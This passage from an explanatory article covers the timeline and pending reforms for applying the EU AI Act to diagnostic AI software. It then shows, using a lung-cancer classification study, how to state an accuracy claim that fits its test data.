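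These requirements do not yet bind makers of pathology software. They apply to AI in regulated products such as medical devices from 2 August 2028, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026. By that update, standards bodies had published only one of the technical standards meant to help companies comply, and it covers quality management. Nobody has officially settled how many tumour types or hospitals a test set needs to be "sufficiently representative".

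The rules may change again first. In 2026, lawmakers exempted machinery from direct application of the AI Act but gave diagnostic products no comparable exemption, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act omnibus provisional deal announced*. However, the European Commission proposed a separate reform of the medical device rules, including the IVDR, in December 2025, according to Trevino's *Everyone Is Only Reading The MDR Half Of Europe's Reform*. The TÜV association warned in *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (2026) that this reform could take medical devices out of the AI Act. The association has an interest in the outcome because its members earn money by testing and certifying products. The European Parliament plans to vote on the reform in December 2026, according to Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos de productos* (2026).

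### Making a claim fit its data

Researchers can apply the same discipline without a regulator. One of the 22 lung studies, *Using a convolutional neural network for classification*, tested its model on 65 samples from a French academic centre and reported 85% accuracy. Someone could summarise this as "AI diagnoses lung cancer with 85% accuracy".

That summary is too broad. The model's task was to distinguish squamous from non-squamous tumours, so the 85% does not measure whether it can tell cancer from benign tissue. The samples came from one centre, and with only 65 of them, the 95% margin of error is about nine percentage points. The data support a narrower claim: "On 65 samples of non-small cell lung cancer from one French centre, the model distinguished squamous from non-squamous tumours with 85% accuracy (95% confidence interval about 76% to 94%)."
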